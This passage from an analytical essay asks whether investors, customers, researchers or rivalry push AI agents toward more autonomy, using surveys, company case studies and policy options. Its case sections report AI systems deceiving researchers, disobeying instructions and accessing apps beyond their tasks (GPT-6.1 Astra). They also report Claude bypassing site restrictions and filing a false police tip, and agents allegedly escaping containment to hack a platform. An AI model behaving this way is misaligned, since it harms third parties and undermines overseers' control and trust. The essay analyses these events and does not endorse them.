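*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of preferences measure what workers want from AI, but workers have to use whatever their employer has already deployed. The people who choose the product may hardly use it themselves. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, respondents used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

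Those executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. American employees, asked the same questions, expected a 0.5% increase. These figures are forecasts rather than preferences, and the two groups cover different countries. Still, a manager and an employee who both say they want more AI may expect different results.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 finance executives why their companies had invested in AI. On a scale from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important), improving production efficiency averaged 2.9 and improving labor productivity 2.7. Reducing labor costs averaged 2.0, though it reached 2.3 at companies with 500 or more employees. Executives may prefer to talk about productivity than about payroll, and improving labor productivity can also mean producing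 the same amount with fewer people. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, which is another reason to treat stated motives carefully.

None of the nine motives that Baslandze and colleagues listed concerned how much an AI system should do without supervision. The best evidence on that comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 306 people who build agents and concentrated on 86 systems that organizations were using or piloting between April and November 2025. These builders mostly buy their models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, then decide how much freedom the agent gets.

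Eighty percent of the builders wanted higher productivity, and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks. Yet 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The two findings are compatible because an agent can save a clinician an hour preparing an insurance request even if the clinician still has to check the result. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, mainly because they could not rely on agents to always behave correctly.

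This counts against the simple demand-pull view that customers always want as much autonomy as they can get. But it also suggests that the limit depended on reliability. If a company lets an agent take only ten steps because it tends to fail on the eleventh, the company will allow more when it gets a better model, even if its wants haven't changed and investors apply no pressure. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks, and the builders of successful systems may be more careful than others. A survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), similarly reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises, but a vendor's figure deserves little weight by itself.

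Official surveys are much larger but cover agents less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 American businesses, around 10% of those the Census Bureau contacted. Of the businesses using AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Of those that had used it to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The survey ran from November 2025 to early 2026, before auto mode existed.

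Large customers also matter more to a developer than the average business does. They provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and their wishes could differ completely from those of a typical American firm without changing the Census figures. A Federal Reserve (2026) note illustrates how much the choice of respondents matters. In late 2025, AI adoption was 18% in a survey that counted every firm equally and 78% in another that weighted firms by number of employees.

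Survey results also depend on who answers for the company. For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, who may not know how staff use AI on their own. According to Technopolis, which worked on the survey, 16% of the businesses used AI, and agents were the least common type. In American data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It also found that workers sometimes adopted AI without any formal decision by the firm. In those cases the demand comes from the workers, even though the company is officially the customer.

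### The public and the people an agent affects

Members of the public gave answers much like the builders'. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presented 289 American adults who had used AI with scenarios from nine areas of life. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept some oversight or the final say. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent or expected it to save them money, and less when they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Claude Code's users similarly rejected far more of the agent's plans than of its individual actions. The 2026 study's sample is small, though, and people who have never tried AI may be warier.

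The respondents were imagining an agent that worked for them. Other people bear some of an agent's risk without choosing its settings, such as a patient whose insurance request it prepares or a person whose data leaks through code that nobody checked. These surveys don't cover what limits such people would want on somebody else's agent. Sales figures wouldn't reflect their wishes either, because they aren't the buyers. A developer that says it is responding to demand is describing the wishes of people who may bear only a fraction of the harm from a failure.

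### What AI researchers say about automating their own work

If researchers' own ambitions drive autonomy, researchers should want the systems they are building. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They also expected agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers, much like the automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build.

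These answers make enthusiasm alone a less convincing explanation, but they don't rule it out. People do work on things that frighten them, because they are curious, believe careful people should get there first, or expect a rival to do it anyway. Field and colleagues asked about dangers and forecasts, and 25 interviews cannot represent a whole field. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. It would be more informative to ask the company researchers whether they would slow down if every competitor did the same. A yes would point to rivalry rather than to their own aims or their employer's.

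*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities and not a survey, says that agents became more autonomous in 2025 as companies released more of them, and that doubts about their reliability, security and trustworthiness had become barriers to adoption. This agrees with what the builders told Pan and colleagues, and it suggests that buyers were not impatient for developers to remove the controls.

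### Stated wishes and actual use

People use AI much less than their stated wishes suggest. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that for fewer than 3% of job tasks, at least half of the people doing the task used AI for it at all. The Stanford workers favored complete automation for 46.1% of tasks. The surveys cover different tasks and years, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

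The wording of the Stanford question probably accounts for some of the gap. Workers had to assume that the AI could do the task completely, which removed the risk of failure, and they weren't given a price. Real agents fail and cost money, and an employer may not allow them. A wish expressed under these conditions is closer to what Mowery and Rosenberg called a need than to economic demand.

Shao and colleagues make a similar comparison with records from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai's use around the start of 2025. They take this as a sign of unmet need. They may be right, but some of those occupations could employ few people, and a chatbot that waits for each request can't do much of what the workers had in mind.

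Programming is the main exception, since many of Claude Code's users already let it run some commands without approval. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asks software developers to say in their own words what they would not want AI to handle and why, then places the answers on a five-level scale of autonomy. That question suits this group better than most. The answers alone don't show whether developers keep to the limits they describe, but a company could link them to the same developers' logs. If developers who said they wanted to check each command routinely approved everything, that would be evidence of fatigue or of the influence of defaults. Those who said they wanted the agent to work alone but kept the approval prompts on might be following their employer's rules.

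## Cases in which money and autonomy pulled apart

Because funding and autonomy grew together, the cases where they diverged are more informative than the overall trend. For example, one developer built a highly autonomous agent without investors, and one company risked billions of dollars to keep a limit in place.

### An agent without investors

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. It takes instructions through messaging apps and can read files, send messages and run commands with very little supervision. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had spent 13 years building a PDF software company. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he built the first prototype in an hour because he "was annoyed" that nothing like it existed. *Peter Steinberger*, a page on the fan site OpenClaw Launchpad, dates the project to November 2025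 and reports more than 200,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

A developer can evidently offer a great deal of autonomy without investors. Steinberger built the program and was its first user, and many other people turned out to want the same thing. This supports demand pull, though stars are a poor measure of use because people can bookmark a program without running it.

The money came about three months later. Meta and OpenAI both made Steinberger offers, and he joined OpenAI in mid-February 2026. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger wrote in a post, quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project. In this case autonomy attracted the money,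 the reverse of what the funding explanation proposes.

However, Steinberger needed only an hour because companies with investors had already spent billions of dollars on models that could use tools and follow long instructions. He mostly connected such a model to a computer and let it act. OpenClaw is therefore evidence about who loosens the controls on a capable model, but not about who funds its development. Model suppliers also earn money when OpenClaw's users pay for tokens.

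A free project also avoids some of the costs that a company faces when its product fails. If OpenClaw deleted somebody's email, Steinberger had no paying customers to lose. As in the worked example about approvals, the cost of failures can make a company more cautious than its customers. Large developers may have been slower than a hobbyist to offer this much autonomy because they had more money at stake.

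### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

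OpenAI had wanted to sell this autonomy, and customers would presumably have bought it. But the company gave up an early release after filing draft papers for a share sale. This counts against a crude version of the funding explanation, in which a developer releases whatever will bring in money soonest.

The decision probably cost OpenAI little, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about six weeks after the earliest possible release of GPT-6.1, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Suppose the new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, an invented figure. At the company's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, a six-week delay would have cost about $75 million. If a scandal over a deceptive agent would have cost $3 billion, making that scandal 2.5 percentage points less likely would have offset that loss, so a company that cared only about revenue could have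 made the same decision.

Buyers might not have been happy with GPT-6.1 either. An agent that opens apps without permission is a worse product for most businesses, even if it needs less help. The builders Pan and colleagues surveyed limited their agents mainly because they couldn't rely on them. OpenAI may have judged that its customers would feel the same way.

The later release gives some reason to think the delay helped. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. Gray Swan has no comparable figure for GPT-6.1, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, a company that delayed only for appearances would have had little reason to fix the behavior.

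A longer or repeated delay would be stronger evidence that OpenAI was putting safety ahead of revenue. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If it keeps to those requirements while a competitor takes its customers, the lost revenue will be much harder to explain as an investment in its reputation.

### Tests without live internet access

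Anthropic also restricted its models internally in 2026. On 9 October it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including submitting forms and working around site restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

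Anthropic's own researchers had wanted access to the real internet because it would let them test how an agent behaves on websites that nobody designed for testing. Without it, they have to build imitations or use saved pages, which takes work and may miss some of the behavior they are looking for. Anthropic gave up research quality and probably time, but no direct sales, because customers don't pay for internal evaluations.

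The company had taken more expensive steps over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping". A pause in training can delay the next product, so it is better evidence of restraint than a change to internal tests. But Anthropic was short of computing power that quarter, and if it could use the idle training machines to serve customers, the pause may have cost less than it seems.

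By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had added a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it removed all live access from the tests. Later that month it did nearly the opposite for customers, announcing that most of its other Claude apps would start in auto mode.

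These decisions may be consistent. Tests often deliberately push a model toward bad behavior, sometimes without its usual safeguards, while a customer's agent has a classifier checking it. But the decisions also fit a company that restrains autonomy where it would lose little by doing so and extends it where customers are paying. Anthropic published its prospectus 17 days after disclosing the incidents, and another false police report in those weeks would have been damaging. The suspension shows that Anthropic will give something up after an incident, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it stood to lose sales.

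### What the Defense Department wanted from Claude

Anthropic risked far more in its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses".

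Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the first ban is directly about autonomy, because the second applies however closely people supervise Claude.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and other agencies. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

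The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in February. But Hegseth had already made the wider threat when Amodei refused, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than the agreement. It later estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least a seventh of that $14 billion. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it.

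Of these cases, this one is the strongest evidence against the claim that developers offer more autonomy whenever doing so brings in money. It is also evidence that rivalry is not a complete explanation, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the break and Anthropic did not match it.

#### Other readings of the refusal

Reputation could explain part of Anthropic's behavior. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and staff and customers who believed that might have left if it had dropped the two limits. Investors put $65 billion into the company three months later, so the refusal evidently didn't ruin it. But by then a judge had blocked the government's measures, on 26 March, and Amodei could not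 have counted on that when he refused. A possible gain in reputation seems a poor reason to accept an explicit threat to billions of dollars in revenue.

The refusal also doesn't show that Anthropic opposes autonomy in general. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection would weaken if the models improved. Less than a month after the refusal, Anthropic released the first version of auto mode for Claude Code.

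It is also uncertain how much autonomy the department wanted. Hegseth's main complaint was that a supplier would hold a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a military that depends on a supplier's AI can't let that supplier control lawful uses of it. Even a buyer with no plans for autonomous weapons could reasonably have this concern. A presidential memo in June addressed the same worry. It required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

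Anthropic's limits were also purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department was using Claude. The dispute is therefore better evidence of the terms each side would accept than of how autonomous any military system was.

#### Where the dispute stands

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. So far it has won one case and lost the other.

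| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism and gave it no hearing first | The department had enough grounds to see a security risk in using Claude |

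After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority in the Washington case found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since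 2018.

Without waiting for the courts, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to models tuned for military use. Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the department but may have done little to limit what the department could do. This resembles the selection that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which buyers reward developers that accept fewer limits. How closely the case fits depends on the other suppliers' terms. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", though Amodei told his staff that it was "safety theater".

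### The Navy buys a tanker

A buyer can also turn down autonomy that it has already paid to develop. In 2007 the US Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build the X-47B, an experimental drone about the size of a fighter, to test whether an unmanned combat aircraft could fly from an aircraft carrier. By 2012 the estimated cost had reached $813 million. The drone landed on a carrier in July 2013 without a pilot steering it, and refueled in the air on its own in April 2015.

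The obvious next step was a stealthy drone that could attack distant targets. Northrop Grumman had a financial interest in building it, and Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed the Pentagon for one. In April 2015, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus predicted that the F-35 would almost certainly be the Navy's last manned strike fighter. But in its February 2016 budget, the Pentagon turned the planned drone into an unmanned tanker that would refuel other aircraft. Northrop Grumman left the competition in 2017, and Boeing won an $805 million contract for the tanker, the MQ-25, in 2018.

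The X-47B met its main technical goals, and both Congress and its maker favored a more ambitious drone, but the Navy wanted something else and did not buy a combat version. This is good evidence against the strict technological imperative. It also counts against Kurth's follow-on imperative, since the maker wanted more work but the next order went to a different company.

The case is weaker evidence about autonomy itself. The MQ-25 also flies without a pilot steering it, though operators supervise from the ship, so the Navy rejected a combat mission rather than unmanned flight. It also had practical reasons, since its fighters were spending many of their flights refueling one another, and a tanker would free them for other work at less technical risk. Critics suspected that naval aviators were also protecting their own jobs. The Navy resumed work on unmanned combat aircraft in the 2020s,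 so it may have postponed them rather than refused them. York had expected a similar delay if officials had blocked work on MIRV. As with MIRV, the buyer also paid for the development, so the effects of funding and demand can't be separated in this case.

### A laboratory funded to avoid agency

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio and colleagues call a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A person could ask it whether a proposed action was likely to cause harm, but it would not act on the answer.

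LawZero shows that funding does not inherently lead to more autonomy. Its donors paid for less agentic AI because they wanted it, just as investors pay for agents because they expect to profit from them. But Bengio had argued against building agents before LawZero was funded, so it also reflects his own aims, which the donors made it possible to pursue.

Anthropic's private funding round in May 2026 was more than 2,000 times as large as LawZero's initial funding. This difference could arise just because investors expect agents to make much more money than a system built to answer questions about risk, even if they don't oppose cautious designs.

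A Scientist AI could increase the autonomy of other products. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted harm is too high. Anthropic's classifier already has a similar role in auto mode. A more reliable guardrail would give developers a better argument for removing the remaining approval prompts. Whether removing them would be good depends on how well the guardrail worked.

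LawZero has not yet faced the hardest test of its aims, because it has no product to sell and no investors to satisfy. OpenAI also relied on donations before it created its for-profit arm. If donations no longer cover LawZero's costs and it still declines to build agents for paying customers, that will be much stronger evidence that a developer can resist a funding incentive.

### What a fair sample would need

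People remember these cases because they are unusual. Reporters cover a company that cancels a launch or defies the Pentagon, but few write about a routine update that lets an agent skip one more confirmation. A collection of famous cases will therefore make restraint look more common than it is.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose developers face 160 decisions in which more autonomy would bring in more money. They extend autonomy in 140 of them and refuse to in 20, or 12.5%. If reporters cover 5% of the extensions and 70% of the refusals, readers will hear about 7 extensions and 14 refusals, so refusals will make up two-thirds of the cases they know about.

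A systematic sample would have to start with a list of decisions chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out. Researchers could begin with changes to default settings, because developers often publish them in release notes. They would also need the changes that a company considered and dropped, which are rarely made public. The emails between Amodei and Michael became public only because Anthropic sued. Regulators or auditors could ask developers to keep such records so that researchers could use them without depending on a lawsuit.

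For each decision, one group of researchers could record how much autonomy changed, and another could estimate the money at stake using only documents from before the decision. Keeping the groups separate would stop researchers from seeing a financial motive just because they knew a company had loosened its controls. The researchers should also record who asked for the change, whether a competitor had already made it, and how long any delay lasted, since a release delayed by six weeks shouldn't count the same as one the company abandoned.

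The sample would also need decisions in which more autonomy offered no financial gain. If developers extended autonomy in 87.5% of decisions whether or not it paid, the sample would show no effect of money. To detect a difference between 87.5% and 70%, researchers would need about 80 decisions of each kind by the usual statistical standards, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. They would probably need more, because a handful of companies make most of these decisions and each company's choices tend to be similar.

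Six well-known cases are far too few for such a comparison, and they differ too much to combine. The Pentagon dispute is still valuable on its own, because Anthropic knew about a large threat to its revenue before it refused. A researcher seeking similar cases should look for decisions a developer made after receiving a written offer or threat, and should count the times it gave in as carefully as the times it didn't.

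## Where controls have worked: laboratory, funder, buyer or treaty

Regulators will have to act on autonomous AI products before anyone has collected such a sample, and where they should act depends on which explanation they believe. If researchers' ambitions are the cause, the obvious place to act is the laboratory. If the cause is money, it makes more sense to change what investors know or what a failure costs the developer. If it is customer demand, regulators could change purchasing rules and default settings, and if it is rivalry, they could seek an agreement among the rivals. Governments tried all four approaches with weapons. Since any explanation may be wrong, a measure is more attractive if it would still do some good when the cause is something else.

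### Laboratories

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. The government then closed its biological weapons facilities at Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas and converted them to other uses. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, recalls that arms control specialists mostly thought the problem had gone away. But the Soviet Union kept a large secret biological weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

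The convention bans the development of biological weapons but does not mention research, and it has no inspection system. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, shows why research is hard to police. Working out the structure of ricin, a plant poison, is respectable biochemistry and also a step toward making the poison. He thought outsiders could often tell offensive from defensive work, but only by making assumptions about the government's intentions, the very thing they wanted to find out. The Soviet program continued partly because Soviet officials believed American defensive research was a cover for weapons work. The American closures probably lasted because the government that ran the laboratories no longer wanted the weapons.

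American scientists discovered in the 1940s that they could make some clouds release rain, and about twenty years later the United States secretly used the technique in the Vietnam War. In *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion to his study of military research, Leitenberg calls the review before its use grossly inadequate. Disclosure led almost immediately to negotiations, and a 1977 treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification. The treaty did not restrict research, which was sensible because farmers also wanted rain.

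Laboratory researchers can also refuse to take part. In 1966, 22 scientists wrote to President Johnson to condemn the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and more than 5,000 had signed by the following February. Leitenberg credits the letter and diplomatic pressure with forcing the program's cancellation. A petition against nuclear testing a decade earlier achieved much less. Protest is a weak remedy if researchers' own ambitions are the problem, because the people best placed to refuse want the technology.

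The closest AI equivalent to a limit on research is a required test before a company releases a model or uses it internally. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It does not require their models to pass an independent test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, but the company set the standard and could have released the model anyway.

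Testing only before release would miss some of the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped protected environments inside OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. A rule on internal use could cover such agents, but it would have to require secure containment before testing. Tests can themselves cause harm, as happened when Anthropic's models acted on real websites during evaluations.

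A required test could catch a dangerous model whether investors, customers or researchers had wanted it, so it depends less than most measures on knowing who drove the model's development. Its main weakness is that it examines only the model, while autonomy also depends on what people let the model do. A model could pass in March and be running with far fewer human approvals by August. Outsiders could also give it more freedom, as Steinberger did with OpenClaw.

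### Funders

American officials often stopped paying for weapons in development, including the B-70 bomber and a crewed space plane called Dyna-Soar. Leitenberg finds that they did so because a program was becoming obsolete, cost too much or did not work, and almost never to restrain the arms race. A rare exception came from 1973 to 1975, when Senator Thomas McIntyre, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on military research, got Congress to remove research money for more accurate submarine missiles. He argued that the administration itself denied seeking such accuracy. That argument no longer worked once official strategy put more weight on precise strikes.

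Governments can influence Anthropic's funding only indirectly, because no legislature votes on its research budget. One way is to require companies to tell investors about the risks. Congress tried something similar with weapons in the mid-1970s, when it required "arms control impact statements" for nuclear programs and others costing over $250 million in total or $50 million a year. The first set, in August 1976, covered 16 of an estimated 70 programs, mostly in a paragraph each, and arrived after Congress had authorized the spending. Later statements were much better written but still justified decisions the administration had already made. Leitenberg thinks this was unavoidable, because no agency would openly criticize another's policy. Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment, which answered only to Congress, had much more influence.

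Anthropic's prospectus has a similar weakness, since the company was describing its own risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages covered risk factors, including the danger that more autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts this section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares the next month. They may have read the disclosures carefully, since a risk to outsiders matters to an investor only if the company is likely to pay for it. Disclosure to investors will do even less to limit autonomy if users are the ones extending it.

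Companies can also limit investors' power over them, as Anthropic does through its founders' votes and its trust. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he considers a sound governance body but not one designed for safety. This structure would help if investors were pressing for more autonomous products against the founders' wishes, but if the founders wanted such products themselves, it would protect them from outside shareholders who preferred caution.

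Liability is more robust because it changes the cost of a failure whatever the reason for the decision. In the worked example, the customer wanted approvals again after bearing a larger share of the loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. But it compensates only individuals, so a business whose database an agent deletes would have to rely on its contract or other law. Liability also does little about harm that victims can't trace or that the developer can't afford to compensate.

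Regulators can also raise the expected cost of failure. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it might examine whether a company described a default as safer than its own tests supported. The inquiry could also uncover the dated internal documents that outsiders lack, though the commission may never publish them.

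The November lawsuit seeks much more. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted just after the filing that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

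If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the order would slow those companies whatever their motives, but it would not necessarily stop autonomy from rising. The companies could keep removing approval steps from products that use existing models, and developers outside the case could also continue.

### Buyers

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it depends on the Pentagon, as the buyer, continuing to want limits. In 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over a limit that Anthropic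 had imposed as a supplier.

Civilian buyers have less control over what developers offer, so governments can set rules on their behalf. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign the oversight to competent people. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk categories, so the Act would not have prevented Claude Code's change of default.

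A simpler rule would require every agent to start in a mode that asks for approval. This could substantially limit autonomy if developers are driving its growth, because three-quarters of interactive Claude Code sessions still started with approval prompts on before the default changed. But if users are driving it, many will switch the prompts off, as some were already doing. The rule would also have to cover every product sold in a country. Otherwise, customers who dislike prompts could move to a rival that ignored the rule, or to a free agent such as OpenClaw.

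#### When approval is only clicking

Restrictions also have drawbacks. If a hospital's agent finds a security flaw at midnight and has to wait until morning for permission to fix it, attackers have until then to exploit it. Feng and colleagues point out that human involvement can make the result worse when the information is too complex for a person to follow. In the worked example, requiring ten approvals would have left society better off than requiring none, but worse off than requiring three.

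People may also approve actions without reading them. If Anthropic's testers and its classifier make mistakes independently, together they would miss 0.864 × 0.11, or about 9.5%, of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Out of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the testers would catch only about 15 of the 110 that the classifier missed.

If one command in 10,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), people would have to answer about 670,000 prompts to catch each additional one, which would take roughly 560 hours at three seconds a prompt. Asking only about actions that look irreversible, which made up 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's data, would reduce this to less than five hours if those actions included all the dangerous commands. People would probably also read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. The case against requiring approval for every action is therefore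 strong, but it is much weaker for the few irreversible ones.

#### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that the agent stays within a given level. That body, which could be a company, a government institute or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or working environment changed. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

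The certificates remain a proposal, and a certificate that listed only a product's maximum level would not have shown the most important recent change. Users could already switch off Claude Code's approvals before August 2026, so its maximum level did not rise when auto mode became the default. A more useful certificate would also list the default level. Renewal could be a burden for a product that changes every day, and a heavier one for hobbyists than for large companies. Even an accurate level may be a poor guide to safety, because an agent that can do serious damage after one careless approval is nearly as risky as one that needs no approval.

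Certificates would help buyers who want less autonomy and can't tell which products offer it. Buyers who want more may use the same certificates to find the most autonomous agent. If investors are driving developers to make their products more autonomous, certificates would let them easily compare companies, and a high level of autonomy could become a selling point.

### Treaties

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites for defense against long-range missiles, later reduced to one. It also banned developing or testing sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the treaty to a group of American experts whose theories about preventing nuclear war became the basis for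 the US government's negotiations with the Soviet Union.

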